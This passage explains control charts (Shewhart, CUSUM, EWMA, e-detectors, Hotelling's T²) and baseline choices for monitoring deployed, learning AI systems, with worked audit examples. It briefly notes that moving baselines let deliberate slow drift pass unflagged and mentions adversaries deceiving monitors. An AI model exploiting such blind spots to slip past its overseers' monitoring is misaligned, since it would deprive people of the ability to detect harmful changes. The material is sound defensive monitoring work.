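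Users normally set k at half the shift they most want to catch. According to Bourazas (2026, *Statistical Process Control*), this gives the shortest delay for that shift of any chart with the same average time to a false alarm. The proof assumes that the user knows the distribution of the data both before and after the change, in which case CUSUM has the best worst-case average delay (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022, *E-detectors*). Few people who monitor an AI system know the distribution after the change.

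The exponentially weighted moving average chart, or EWMA, plots an average in which older points count for less:

z(new) = λx + (1 − λ)z(old)

The average starts at μ. With λ = 0.2, the newest point has 20 per cent of the weight, the one before it 16 per cent and the one before that 12.8 per cent. After n points, the limits are μ ± Lσ√(λ/(2 − λ) × [1 − (1 − λ)^(2n)]), where L sets their width. An average varies less than single points do, so these limits are much narrower than Shewhart's. With λ = 0.2 and L = 2.938, they settle at about μ ± 0.98σ.

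*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a chapter of an online textbook on quality control, gives average run lengths for all three charts. It assumes that the user knows μ and σ.

| Shift in the mean | Shewhart, 3σ limits | CUSUM, k = 0.5, h = 5 | EWMA, λ = 0.2, L = 2.938 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 370.40 | 465.44 | 465.48 |
| 0.5σ | 155.22 | 38.00 | 40.36 |
| 1σ | 43.89 | 10.38 | 10.36 |
| 2σ | 6.30 | 4.01 | 3.71 |
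| 3σ | 2.00 | 2.57 | 2.36 |

CUSUM detects a shift of one standard deviation more than four times as fast as the Shewhart chart, and it gives fewer false alarms. The Shewhart chart is slightly faster for a shift of three standard deviations, which is why many users run both. The choice between CUSUM and EWMA hardly matters at these settings.

After a repair, staff can make a CUSUM chart more sensitive, in case the repair failed, by starting the total at h/2 instead of zero. This head start cuts the average delay in detecting a one-sigma shift from 10.4 points to 6.35, while the average time to a false alarm falls only from 465 points to 430. It would also suit a model that has just been updated, but only if updates are rare. Each restart discards the evidence in the old total, so a team that restarts its chart with every daily update could miss a slow decline indefinitely.

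### The set-up phase and the monitoring phase

The run lengths in the table hold only if μ and σ are known, but in practice statisticians have to estimate them. They therefore estimate the limits from past data in a set-up phase (Phase I), then compare new data with those limits in a monitoring phase (Phase II). The textbook's earlier chapter, *Shewhart Control Charts in Phase I*, recommends at least 25 groups of four or five measurements. Each group should come from a short stretch of production, so that the spread within it reflects only common causes.

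The old data may also contain special causes, which widen the limits if they stay in. In the chapter's example, a factory measured the electrical resistance of 25 groups of five coils. One group varied far too much, and the records showed that a new supplier's materials had arrived that day. Two more groups had unusual averages, one because an oven was too hot and the other because someone had used the wrong die. The factory could prevent all three problems, so the statistician removed those groups and recalculated the limits. The staff also kept a list of the causes so that operators would know where to look when the chart signals later.

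A fourth group was also outside the limits, and nobody could find out why. The chapter's approach is to remove it too and collect more data. That is risky for an AI audit, because if a team leaves out every bad week it cannot explain, its baseline will make the system look better than it is.

Even with clean data, control limits are based on estimates. In a simulation of 25 groups, the usual estimate of σ was too low half the time, and one time in ten it was less than 90 per cent of the true value. When the estimate is too low, the limits are too narrow and produce extra false alarms. One remedy is to widen the limits until the average time to a false alarm reaches its target with 90 per cent probability. In the textbook's example with 100 past observations, this raised the EWMA multiplier from 2.938 to 3.384.

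### An audit of 400 cases a week

Suppose a company's model answers customers' questions, and every week staff grade a random sample of 400 answers. The baseline failure rate is 2 per cent, and the company has set a specification limit of 5 per cent.

The usual chart for a proportion, the p chart, has limits at p ± 3√(p(1 − p)/n). Here p is 0.02 and n is 400, so the standard error is 0.7 percentage points and the upper control limit is 2 + 3 × 0.7 = 4.1 per cent. The lower limit would be negative, so the chart has none and cannot signal an improvement. The company expects 8 failures a week, and the chart signals at 17 or more.

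If the failure rate rises to 3 per cent, the expected number of failures per week rises to 12, and the binomial distribution gives a 9.8 per cent chance of 17 or more in any one week. The chart therefore takes an average of 1/0.098, or about ten weeks, to signal. In about one case in eight, it will still not have signalled after 20 weeks.

False alarms are more common than the three-sigma rule suggests. Counting only the upper limit, a normal distribution would give a false alarm about every 740 weeks. But the number of failures has a longer tail on the high side, so false alarms come about every 297 weeks. SAS's *PCHART Statement*, the manual for a statistics program, describes limits based on a chosen probability instead of a multiple of the standard error. In this audit, that would raise the signal threshold to 18 failures. False alarms would then come about every 710 weeks, but a rise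 to 3 per cent would take nearly 17 weeks to detect.

For a CUSUM, the team can add up the counts directly. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives the allowance as k = (d − a)/ln(d/a), where a is the acceptable mean and d is the mean to detect. With a = 8 and d = 12, this is 9.87, which the team rounds to 10. Each week the team adds the number of failures to the total, subtracts 10 and replaces any negative result with zero. The chart signals when the total reaches 10. Four weeks with 12, 13, 11 and 14 failures give totals of 2, 5, 6 and 10, so the chart signals in the fourth week, although no week reached 17 failures.

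| True failure rate | p chart, signal at 17 failures | CUSUM, k = 10, signal at 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (unchanged) | about 297 weeks | about 360 weeks |
| 3% | about 10 weeks | about 5.5 weeks |
| 5% | about 1.3 weeks | about 1.5 weeks |

The CUSUM almost halves the delay in detecting the small rise and has fewer false alarms, but it takes slightly longer to detect the large rise. If the model answers 100,000 questions a week, a rise from 2 to 3 per cent means 1,000 extra failures every week. On average, about 10,000 extra failures would occur before the p chart signalled and about 5,500 before the CUSUM did, while the model still met its specification.

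These figures assume that the company knows its baseline exactly. Suppose it estimated the baseline from 25 weeks of audits, or 10,000 cases, and by chance found 180 failures instead of the expected 200. A count that low or lower happens about one time in twelve. The company would then set the control limit at 3.8 per cent and act on 16 failures. If the true rate were still 2 per cent, it would have a false alarm every 131 weeks instead of every 297.

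The 25 weeks are a larger obstacle than the arithmetic, because the model has to stay the same for that whole period before monitoring begins. Cursor's Composer could go through more than 30 versions in a week. A weekly sample of 400 cases would contain about 12 from each version, and at a failure rate of 2 per cent most versions would show no failures. One response is to update the baseline as the system changes, but this brings its own difficulties.

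### Inputs, outcomes and the relation between them

The audit charts only the failure rate, so when that rate rises the team still has to find out why. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (Feng, Phillips and colleagues, 2022) describes which charts a hospital could use to detect each kind of change. In the paper, X stands for a model's inputs and Y for the outcome it tries to predict. Its running example is a hypothetical system that warns staff when a patient's blood pressure is about to fall dangerously low.

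The simplest option is to chart the outcome Y itself, such as the share of patients who have an episode of low blood pressure, on a Shewhart, CUSUM or EWMA chart. If the outcome varies with the season, the hospital can predict each value from the time of year and chart the difference between the prediction and the result.

The same charts work for a single input, such as heart rate, and multivariate charts can follow several inputs together. Charting inputs doesn't require outcomes, so it can give an early warning. But inputs can change a great deal without making the predictions worse.

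The relation between X and Y, which the model learned, is harder to monitor. The obvious method, charting a measure of performance such as the average prediction error, doesn't show whether the error grew because the hospital started to receive different patients or because the same kind of patient now has different outcomes, and the two call for different repairs. Feng and colleagues therefore suggest methods that respond only to changes in the relation, by comparing the original model with one refitted to the data after a possible change point. These methods generally need a simple statistical model, so for a neural network the hospital would apply them to a small correction model that adjusts the network's predictions.

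In a simulation, Feng and colleagues gave the warning system one new patient at each time step. At step 30, they slightly shifted the average starting blood pressure and made a larger change to the relation between inputs and outcome. Each chart had a false alarm rate of 5 per cent, and monitoring detected the change at step 35. The simulation illustrates the method on data the researchers designed themselves, and they acknowledge that very few studies have tested continuous monitoring on streams of medical data.

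Feng and colleagues also state that their advice on charts concerns locked models, so it applies only partly to a learning system, whose own answers may also have changed. To test for this, a team can rerun the system on an anchor set, a fixed set of cases with trusted labels that it keeps out of training. The inputs and correct answers stay the same, so if the results change, the model has changed. The hospital's charts include no such check because a locked model does not need one.

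### Where the assumptions fail

The run lengths above apply when each result arrives promptly, is independent of the others, and is unaffected by the model's prediction. Deployed AI systems often violate all three conditions.

Late results add to the delay. If the company in the audit needs four weeks to grade its sample, a rise to 3 per cent takes 14 weeks to appear on the p chart. In medicine the wait can be much longer. For a model that predicts whether patients will survive for 30 days, Feng and colleagues suggest also charting how well it predicts survival for five days. They do not require this substitute to meet the strict standards for substitute outcomes in drug trials, because a false alarm does much less harm than a wrong conclusion about a treatment. But the substitute may fail to change when the real outcome does, so a hospital still needs the slower chart.

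Correlation between results is less visible. Suppose the 400 cases come from 40 users with ten questions each, and any two results from the same user have a correlation of 0.1. The variance of the weekly count is then 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9 times as large as the p chart assumes. The limit of 4.1 per cent is therefore only 2.2 standard deviations above the mean instead of three, and false alarms are several times as frequent. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) argues that such dependence is normal for deployed language models, since each prompt may depend on earlier answers, on the user's reactions and on what the model's tools return. Xie recommends looking for changes in the distribution of a score given everything that came before, which is harder to estimate than an average.

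Factories have the same problem when sensors take readings in quick succession. Chang and Ghafariasl describe two remedies. One is to keep only every tenth reading, which makes the chart ten times slower and may not remove the correlation. The other is to forecast each value from the previous ones and chart the forecast errors. This uses all the data but can miss slow drift, because forecasts that follow recent values will also follow a gradual decline, and the errors may stay small throughout.

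Shifts are hardest to detect when predictions alter the outcomes. Suppose the blood pressure system gives 100 warnings and 80 of them are right. Staff treat the patients and prevent 60 of the 80 episodes. Only 20 episodes then follow the 100 warnings, so a chart will show that 20% of the warnings were correct instead of 80%. As Feng and colleagues note, the more effective the system is, the faster its performance will seem to deteriorate. A hospital could hide the predictions for a random group of patients and observe their outcomes, but it may be unethical to withhold a useful warning. Statistical corrections avoid this problem but require strong assumptions, which would have to hold at every moment of monitoring. Feng and colleagues know of no definitive solution. If the model trains on these same outcomes, its training data is distorted too, and it may learn to give fewer warnings because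 its earlier ones worked.

### Many charts at once

A team can learn little from a single failure rate about a system that does many things, so it will want to chart other measurements too, such as refusals, response times and errors in each language. Each new chart adds false alarms. With twenty independent three-sigma charts, the chance of at least one false alarm in a given period is 1 − 0.9973^20, or 5.3 per cent, so the team will have a false alarm about every 19 periods, compared with every 370 for a single chart. Moving the limits out to about 3.8 standard deviations restores the interval to 370 periods, but each chart then takes over 400 points to detect a one-sigma shift instead of 44.

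Multivariate charts deal with this by reducing several measurements to one statistic. The best known is Hotelling's T²:

T² = (x − μ)′ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here x is the list of current measurements, μ is the list of their means, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each measurement varies and how the measurements move together. T² measures how far x is from μ, giving more weight to combinations of measurements that rarely occur.

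The length of a model's answers and the time it takes to write them might have a correlation of 0.9. If both are 1.5 standard deviations above their means, T² is only 2.4, because long answers normally take longer. If the answers are 1.5 standard deviations shorter than average but take 1.5 standard deviations longer, T² is 45. The limit is 11.8 at the same false alarm rate as a three-sigma chart, so only the second case signals. Two separate Shewhart charts would miss it because each measurement is well inside its own limits.

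Hotelling's chart, like Shewhart's, judges each point alone, so it is slow to detect small shifts. Statisticians have developed multivariate versions of CUSUM and EWMA to detect them. All these multivariate charts become harder to set up as the number of measurements grows, because the covariance matrix has to be estimated from past data. For 20 measurements, the matrix contains 210 separate values. A language model's numerical representation of a text may contain 768 numbers, which gives 295,296 values. Teams therefore have to compress the data first, and the chart will not show changes in anything the compression discards.

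### E-detectors

All these charts have accurate false alarm rates only if the data follow the distribution that the designer assumed. An e-detector is a newer kind of statistic that needs weaker assumptions. Shin and colleagues define it as a running quantity M that is never negative and meets one condition while no change has occurred:

E[M at time τ] ≤ E[τ]

The time τ may come from any stopping rule that uses only the data so far, and the condition must hold for every distribution that the user counts as "no change". The user picks a number α between 0 and 1 and signals as soon as M reaches 1/α. The average time to a false alarm is then at least 1/α, because the condition implies that the average time of the signal is at least the average of M at that time, and M is then at least 1/α.

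*Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) explains the idea as gambling. In every period, a gambler bets one new unit of money that a change has just begun. Until a change occurs, the bets make no money on average, so the gambler's expected total after n periods should be no more than n. A much larger total is evidence of a change.

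In the 400-case audit, each failure could multiply the stakes by 0.03/0.02 = 1.5, and each success by 0.97/0.98, or about 0.99. The average multiplier is exactly 1 if the failure rate is 2 per cent (0.02 × 1.5 + 0.98 × 0.97/0.98), and less than 1 if the rate is lower. A week with 8 failures cuts the stakes by more than half, while a week with 12 multiplies them by 2.4. The total, M, follows the rule M(new) = L × (M(old) + 1), where L is the week's multiplier and 1 is the new stake. To guarantee an average of at least 300 weeks between false alarms, the company signals when M reaches 300. At a failure rate of 3 per cent, one unit growing at its typical rate reaches 300 in six or seven weeks, not much slower than the CUSUM.

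Shin and colleagues do not require the data to be independent or to follow one fixed distribution. The guarantee holds even if the failure rate in the audit varies, as long as it stays below 2 per cent. But in this version, each case must have at most a 2 per cent chance of failure given everything that came before it. A failure that makes the same user's next question more likely to fail can break this condition.

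The company can allow for correlated cases by betting once a week on the overall rate r, with the multiplier 1 + 40(r − 0.02). Correlation within a week then does no harm, as long as each week's expected rate, given the earlier weeks, is at most 2 per cent. But at a failure rate of 3 per cent, a unit now takes about 19 weeks to grow to 300, roughly three times as long as before, even if the cases are independent.

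E-detectors also help when there are many charts. The average of several e-detectors is itself an e-detector, so a company with twenty measurements can average their totals and keep the threshold of 300, whether or not the measurements are independent. If only one measurement has changed and the others contribute almost nothing, its total has to reach 20 × 300 = 6,000. At a growth of 2.4 times a week, that takes about three and a half weeks longer than reaching 300 on its own chart. That compares well with separate Shewhart charts, where guarding against false alarms made the delay about nine times as long.

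The guarantee covers only the average time to a false alarm, so the first one may still come in week three. Shin and colleagues also have a version that limits the chance of ever having a false alarm, but it takes longer to detect a change the longer the process has run beforehand. They prove near-optimal delays only for certain kinds of data.

The user must also know enough about the process before the change to set up a game that does not favour the gambler. In the audit, naming a maximum failure rate is enough. For free text, Zhou and colleagues point out that nobody knows the exact average of a score before the change. They estimate it from a sample of earlier data, so the guarantee is only approximate, but it becomes more accurate as the sample grows. They also test how small the sample can be.

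Shin and colleagues set such a limit for the results of a basketball team, the Cleveland Cavaliers. They counted any period in which the team lost by at least one point on average as "no change", and otherwise assumed only that no game would end with a margin of more than 80 points. With a threshold of 1,000 games, the e-detector signalled during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James had returned to the team. The researchers chose the one-point limit by deciding which results counted as poor, which did not require a long stable record.

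A company could likewise define "no change" as any failure rate up to its specification limit of 5 per cent. The failure rate could then vary below that limit as the model learned, without using up the allowance for false alarms. However, the company would get no warning of a rise from 2 to 3 per cent.

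## Choosing a baseline when the system is meant to change

A control chart's baseline is the reference data used to set its limits. A fixed baseline comes from a single set-up phase. With a moving baseline, the team keeps recalculating the limits from recent results, such as the last 50. A factory that wants its process to stay the same can normally use a fixed baseline. If a system is meant to learn, a fixed baseline makes successful learning look like a fault, because the system no longer behaves as it did at the start. A moving baseline adjusts to learning, but it also adjusts to a slow decline, which the chart can therefore miss.

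A chart can use a moving window of recent data and still keep a fixed baseline. *Sequential Monitoring of Image Streams Using Energy Statistics* (2026) compares the most recent images with a fixed set from the set-up phase. If the process changes permanently, new images gradually fill the recent sample, and its difference from the fixed set grows. With a moving baseline, the new results fill the reference data, so the difference shrinks.

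### A slow drift in numbers

A rolling baseline can hide slow drift. Suppose a measurement drifts by 0.01 standard deviations (σ) per period, and the baseline is the previous 50 periods. Those results are 25.5 periods old on average, so the latest point lies on average only 25.5 × 0.01 = 0.255σ from their mean. With three-sigma limits, and ignoring errors in estimating them, the drift raises the chance of a signal in any period from 0.27 to 0.36 per cent. Over 500 periods, the measurement moves 5σ, but the team can expect only 1.8 alarms instead of 1.35, a difference too small to notice.

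A chart with a fixed baseline has an even chance of signalling within about 90 periods, by which time the measurement has drifted about 0.9σ. That signal is a useful warning if the drift is harmful. If the drift is an improvement, the chart will eventually signal at nearly every point, and staff will stop looking at it.

Some baselines fall between fixed and moving. *No Free Lunch But A Cheaper Supper* (2019), a framework for monitoring data streams, describes a landmark window, which starts at a chosen date and keeps growing. Under a steady drift, the window's mean moves half as far as the system does. A longer moving window also helps a little.

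| Baseline | Distance of the latest point from the baseline mean after 500 periods | Chance that this point signals |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed before the drift began | 5σ | 98% |
| Growing since the drift began | 2.5σ | 31% |
| Last 200 periods | 1σ | 2.3% |
| Last 50 periods | 0.26σ | 0.36% |

The table assumes that σ is known. If the team estimates it as the standard deviation of all the points in the window, the drift widens the limits. Even a drift of a full σ per period, a hundred times faster than in the example, would go unnoticed once it had lasted for the whole window. The latest point would be 25.5σ from the mean of the 50 before it, but the limits would be almost 44σ away. NHS England and NHS Improvement's *Making data count* (2019), a guide to control charts for hospital staff, recommends calculating sigma from the average change between one point and the next. With the faster drift,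 that would put the limits about 3.7σ from the mean, and every point would fall outside them. It would barely help detect the original drift of 0.01σ per period, because the latest point would still be only 0.255σ from the mean.

### An experiment with agents that learn from each other

Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, tried both kinds of baseline on simulated groups of AI agents. They first had to turn the agents' written answers into a number they could chart. At each point in time, they asked every agent the same fixed questions and used an embedding model to convert each answer into a list of numbers. They then measured how much each agent's answers differed from every other agent's and from its own at other times. They used these distances to place the agents on a kind of map, where agents with similar answers lie close together. Finally,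 they measured how much the whole group's positions at one time differed from its positions at every other time, reduced those differences to a single number per time point, and plotted that number on a Shewhart chart.

The main simulation used five agents built on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and a set of 50 questions. Forty had permanent answers, and the answers to the other ten had a 4 per cent chance of changing each round. Each agent started with its own share of the answers in memory and asked another agent five questions every round. In one version, agents stored an answer only if they judged that they did not already have one. In the other, they stored every answer they received and gave more weight to recent memories.

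Both versions scored almost perfectly on the permanent questions. Agents that kept their old answers soon fell to about 20 per cent on the changing questions, the score an agent would get if it knew the answers to only the two questions out of ten for which the simulation kept its own memory up to date. Agents that updated their memories scored much higher, although their accuracy varied more because news took time to spread.

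The researchers then charted the updating agents. With limits set from rounds 100 to 300 and then held fixed, the number drifted below its old average and repeatedly crossed the lower limit, although the agents were only learning. With limits recalculated from the previous 200 rounds, it mostly stayed within them. Helm and colleagues conclude that systems like this one need a moving baseline.

That conclusion depends on what an alarm is supposed to mean. The fixed chart correctly detected that the agents' answers had changed. Its alarms were false only as signs of trouble, because the chart measures how much the answers differ, not whether they are correct. A chart of accuracy would suit a fixed baseline better, since successful learning should keep accuracy up while the answers change. The researchers could calculate accuracy because they had written the questions and the answers. A company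 often learns the right answers late or never, so it may have only a measure of change to chart.

The simulation also differs from live monitoring because it calculated the map from all the rounds together, so each point depended partly on later ones. To run the chart live, a team would have to calculate the map from an earlier reference period and keep it fixed, even if the chart's limits moved.

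### What the researchers prove and what they conjecture

The main result about moving baselines is that a sudden, lasting shift raises the chance of an alarm only until data from after the shift fill the baseline window. Suppose the mean moves by δ and the baseline is the last w points. After m periods, m of those points come from after the shift, so the latest point differs from the baseline mean by only (1 − m/w)δ on average. After w periods the average difference is zero, and Helm and colleagues prove that the chance of an alarm is then the same as if there had been no shift.

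With a moving baseline window of 50 periods, a Shewhart chart has roughly a 35 per cent chance of signalling a 1σ shift within 50 periods. Without any shift, it would have a 13 per cent chance of a false alarm over the same time. If the chart misses the shift during those periods, any later signal would be due to chance, because the baseline will have absorbed the shift. A chart with a fixed baseline could still detect it at each new point.

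A CUSUM does better because it adds up evidence while the shift is still entering the window. With an allowance of 0.5, the total for this shift rises by about 6 on average, enough to pass the usual threshold of 5. But a CUSUM with a moving baseline also stops accumulating evidence once the shift fills the window. The slow drift in the table adds nothing to the total, because 0.255σ is below the allowance.

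The proof assumes that the charted values are independent and follow one fixed distribution while nothing has changed. It also assumes that the shift changes only their mean. If their spread changes too, the chart may behave differently once the window has filled. Helm and colleagues acknowledge that the first assumption fails both in practice and in their own simulation, but say that the results extend to weaker assumptions with more work. They also prove, with further assumptions, that deliberate slow change can go unflagged under a moving baseline.

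They prove that a large enough legitimate change causes alarms when the baseline is fixed. They state that any shift beyond the control limits will trigger an alarm with a probability approaching 1. This is too strong for a single point, because with three-sigma limits a shift of 4σ puts 84 per cent of points outside the limits, but an alarm is practically certain over several points. They also state that a fixed baseline detects harmful drift, but their proof doesn't cover this claim, which can be true only of drift that affects the charted number.

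From these two cases, the researchers conjecture that no monitor of any kind can both tolerate genuine learning and detect harmful drift against every possible adversary. They have not proved this or established the exact conditions under which it would hold. Their results cover two ways of setting limits on a chart that receives only the system's answers.

A monitor that also uses the true outcomes may do better. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a hospital model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The monitor compares the model's error on each new patient with its errors on earlier patients, giving more weight to earlier patients who resemble the current ones. If the hospital starts to treat more young adults, the weights adjust and there is no alarm. If a new microbe makes sepsis more severe in children, the errors become larger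 than the change in patients can explain, and the monitor signals. A second monitor that uses only the inputs does not signal in this case, so staff can infer that the disease has changed rather than the mix of patients.

The method worked on simulated versions of these cases, and Prinster and colleagues report that it also outperformed existing methods on real datasets. This is good evidence that the conflict between tolerating change and detecting harm is less severe for a team that can obtain correct answers. It does not refute the conjecture, because the model in their examples does not learn between alarms and nobody is trying to deceive the monitor.

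### Processes under automatic adjustment

Chemical engineers have long had to monitor processes that keep adjusting themselves. Monitoring is for finding and removing the cause of a disturbance, while adjustment compensates for a disturbance whose cause remains. *Statistical Process Monitoring and Feedback Adjustment* (Box and Kramer, 1992) discusses the reasons for each and the assumptions that people often leave unstated. According to the university's record of the work, listed as Kramer and Box (1992), *Statistical Process Control and Automatic Process Control*, the best way to adjust a process depends on the disturbances, how the process responds and the costs.

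The two can interfere with each other. *Algorithmic Statistical Process Control* (Vander Wiel, Tucker and colleagues, 1992) describes a General Electric plant that made a polymer in batches. The target viscosity was 100 units, which normally took 50 gallons of catalyst (both figures are coded). After each batch, a simple formula set the amount of catalyst for the next one, based on the last viscosity reading and the last amount used.

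Suppose a new raw material raises the viscosity by 10.9 units. The first batch is too high by the full amount, but the formula then cuts the catalyst, so the next batch is about 4.6 units too high and the one after that 3.2. The excess settles at 2.8 units, about a quarter of the original disturbance. An engineer who looks only at viscosity would therefore underestimate the change. Tsung (2001), in *A Note on Statistical Monitoring of Engineering Controlled Processes*, shows that a common type of controller keeps correcting until the average error returns to zero, so a chart of the output has only a short "window of opportunity" to detect the disturbance.

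The plant's figures show that its product became more consistent while the underlying process apparently became less so. In 1988, when skilled operators set the catalyst, the typical deviation from the target was 4.15 units. In 1989, with the formula in use, it was 3.48. The engineers also estimated the deviation without any adjustments, which rose from 6.00 units in 1988 to 8.62 in 1989.

The engineers did not accept this as permanent. They added a CUSUM chart after noticing that the formula could persistently add too much or too little catalyst. The chart's signals led them to a faulty valve that left catalyst in the pipe, and to a limit on how fast the reactors could transfer heat. The plant reprogrammed its temperature control and began to rebuild its heat-exchange system. After the plant introduced the formula and the chart, the standard deviation of viscosity fell by 35 per cent, although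 other engineering work was going on at the same time.

Tsung explains that, under the best possible adjustment in the model, the variance removed from the output reappears in full in the adjustments, so engineers can chart the adjustments as well. In simulations with a slowly wandering disturbance, a chart of the adjustments took 7.6 periods on average to detect a shift of two standard deviations, against 40.9 for a chart of the output. When the disturbance tended to alternate between high and low, the adjustment chart took 56.2 periods and the output chart took 2.9. Engineers rarely know their process well enough to predict which chart will be faster, so Tsung recommends monitoring both together, with limits that account for the extra false alarms.

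A model that retrains every night resembles the polymer plant. If its users' needs start to change faster, retraining may keep its accuracy steady for months by making larger and larger changes, so the accuracy chart would stay flat until retraining could no longer keep up. Charting the updates themselves could give an earlier warning. The chart could track, for example, how many answers to a fixed set of questions differ between one version and the next, or how many memories an agent adds each day.

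Measuring the size of each update is not enough to detect slow drift, though. With the drift of 0.01σ per period, every step is equally small, so a chart of step sizes would stay flat. The polymer plant didn't have this problem because its engineers measured the catalyst from a fixed point, 50 gallons, so a long series of small increases would add up. The corresponding measurement for an AI system is the distance between the current version and the last one that passed full acceptance tests.

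The comparison with a learning model is limited because the plant adjusted one quantity by a known formula. Its engineers could reconstruct the catalyst record from the viscosity record, so they needed to chart only one of them, but nobody can reconstruct a model's weight changes from its accuracy. A model's billions of weights also have no normal value, and a small change in them can cause a large change in behaviour. Measuring updates by their effects on the model's answers therefore makes more sense than measuring the weights, but neither study of feedback adjustment tested this on a learning model.

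### An anchor set beside a moving chart

A team can combine the two baselines by using them on different data. It charts live results against a moving baseline to detect sudden changes. It also regularly reruns an anchor set and compares the results with those of the last qualified version. Gradual drift that hardly shows on the moving chart becomes visible in this second comparison as it accumulates.

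This works only if the right answers in the anchor set stay right. In the five-agent simulation, the 40 permanent questions would have made a good anchor set. Both kinds of agent answered them almost perfectly, so a fixed baseline would not have flagged any learning, and a decline would have meant real damage. On the ten changing questions, agents that learned would have scored worse than agents that did not if the researchers had kept the original answers as the labels.

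A team therefore needs to separate the cases whose correct answers will stay the same from those whose answers may change. A customer-service agent should never reveal one customer's address to another, whatever else it learns, so the team can keep such cases unchanged for years. A question about the refund limit needs a new label whenever the limit changes, and the team should record the date and the reason. Otherwise, nobody will know later whether the score changed because of the agent or the labels.

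If a model slowly gets worse at a task that appears only in live use, the decline can go unnoticed because the anchor set doesn't test that task and the moving chart adapts to the change. The team can add new cases to the anchor set, but should chart them separately at first because they have no history.

### A cap on the total distance

Another remedy is to accept gradual change up to a stated total. A statistical test for this has existed since Bücher, Dette and Heinrichs (2020), in *Are deviations in a gradually varying mean relevant?*, asked whether a slowly changing average had moved further from its starting value than a threshold allowed. Bastian and Dette (2025), in *Multiscale detection of practically significant changes in a gradually varying time series*, improved on it. With μ₀ as the average in a reference period and μ(t) as the average at a later time t, they test the hypothesis

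max |μ(t) − μ₀| ≤ Δ

where Δ is the largest acceptable distance. Their example is the global temperature, with the pre-industrial average as μ₀ and the 1.5 °C of the Paris Agreement as Δ.

The test compares the reference average with the average over every later stretch of data. Short stretches can reveal that the system briefly went beyond the cap, and long ones can reveal that it has stayed slightly beyond it. There are far more short stretches, so the test includes a correction to keep them from producing most of the alarms. As data accumulate, the chance of rejecting the hypothesis tends to 0 if the system has stayed strictly within the cap and to 1 if it has gone beyond it. The average may drift or jump, and the team does not have to specify when the change began.

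For a learning system, the baseline μ₀ would come from the last qualified version, and the allowed deviation Δ would depend on what the use requires. Bastian and Dette acknowledge that Δ needs careful discussion in each application. In climate policy, governments had already agreed on a figure, but a company that runs a customer-service model has to decide for itself how many extra failures it will accept. If it sets Δ too high, the test can miss serious degradation, just as it can with a moving baseline. The test is also designed for a complete series of data, so a team that repeats it every week needs a version that controls false alarms over time.

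A test of this kind assumes that the system is within the cap until the data show otherwise. In the weekly audit of 400 cases, the failure rate at qualification was 2 per cent and the cap is a rise of one percentage point. If the true rate is now exactly 3 per cent, there is about a 15 per cent chance of 16 or more failures in a week, and about the same chance of 8 or fewer. One week's audit therefore can't establish whether the model has kept to the cap if it finds 16 failures, or even if it finds 8, the number expected from the qualified version.

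A company that wants evidence of continued fitness should assume that the failure rate exceeds the cap until the data show otherwise. With a cap of 3 per cent, 24 failures in 1,200 cases over three weeks would be enough at 95 per cent confidence, since a model with a 3 per cent failure rate would have 24 or fewer failures only about 2 per cent of the time. If the model changes every day, however, those data give the average failure rate of about 20 versions, not the rate of the version in use at the end.

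A cap also needs the right measure. A cap on how much the answers may change stops useful learning as well as damage, as any fixed baseline does. A cap on failures lets the model change freely as long as it keeps working, but it misses harm that the audit doesn't count as a failure. The best measures to cap are those that learning should never make worse.

### Changing the baseline by decision

People who use control charts in factories and hospitals usually keep the baseline fixed until they have a reason to replace it. Wheeler's *When Do I Recalculate My Limits?* gives four questions that Perry Regier of Dow Chemical used. Is the process clearly behaving differently? Is the reason known? Is the new behaviour desirable? Does the company intend and expect it to continue? If all four answers are yes, staff should calculate new limits from the data collected since the change. If the process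 has changed but any of the other answers is no, they should leave the limits unchanged and look for the cause or remove it.

A moving baseline does not address any of the four questions. It adapts to unnoticed declines as well as to wanted improvements.

NHS England and NHS Improvement use dice to show how never recalculating control limits can hide a decline. They rolled an ordinary die 15 times, then rolled it 12 more times and added 20 to each result, as if a new treatment had greatly increased the number of patients treated successfully. For the last three points, they used a die with only the numbers 4, 5 and 6, and added 10. These results, between 14 and 16, are a sharp decline from the previous 12, which were between 21 and 26. But a person who never recalculates the limits compares them with the original average of about 3.5 and still sees an improvement.

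Recalculating limits too eagerly causes the opposite problem. In the guide's example, new limits based on four points were too narrow and produced three false alarms in the following weeks, although the process that generated the numbers had not changed. The guide recommends new limits only when the change is statistically significant, staff can identify a real cause, and enough points have followed the change. It also recommends marking each change on the chart so that people can later see which changes had an effect. *Number of points required*, a note on charting software, gives a similar rule. The limits stay provisional until there are at least 12 points, and the software then locks them until there is a signal whose cause the staff understand.

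For AI, the second question is the hardest. Knowing that a model was retrained tells a team when its behaviour changed but not why, and a team that accepts retraining as a known reason will approve every change. It is also hard to collect enough values from one version. Wheeler considers limits temporary until they are based on 15 to 20 values. Cursor's Composer, at one cycle every five hours, would produce that many in three or four days, but each would come from a different version. Limits based on these values would show how much results usually vary between updates, which helps in spotting an unusual update, but not how any one version normally behaves.

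Recording each decision to change the baseline does not by itself stop drift. If a team approves a new baseline every time performance has slipped by half a standard deviation, ten approvals add up to five standard deviations, the same drift that the moving baseline missed. The team can see this in the record only if each entry gives the distance from the last qualified version as well as from the previous baseline. Setting new control limits should therefore not move the cap, and only requalification should reset the point from which the team measures it.

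## Process capability indices applied to model behaviour

A stable process can still fail too often, so manufacturers also use a ratio called the capability index to compare the process's variation with the specification limits. Buyers often require suppliers to reach a minimum index, such as 1.33. An AI developer could set a similar minimum for releasing an update. However, the usual index assumes a stable process and normally distributed measurements, and many scores for AI systems meet neither condition.

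### Room and spread

The simplest index, Cp, divides the distance between the upper and lower specification limits (USL and LSL) by six standard deviations:

Cp = (USL − LSL) / 6σ

Six standard deviations cover 99.73 per cent of a normal distribution, so a process with a Cp of 1 just fits between its limits if its average is exactly in the middle. Cpk allows for an average μ that is off centre, by using the distance to the nearer limit:

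Cpk = min[(USL − μ) / 3σ, (μ − LSL) / 3σ]

NIST's *What is Process Capability?*, a page in the US standards institute's statistics handbook, gives an example with specification limits of 8 and 20 and a standard deviation of 2, so Cp is 12/12 = 1. The average is 16 instead of the midpoint, 14, so Cpk is only 4/6 = 0.67.

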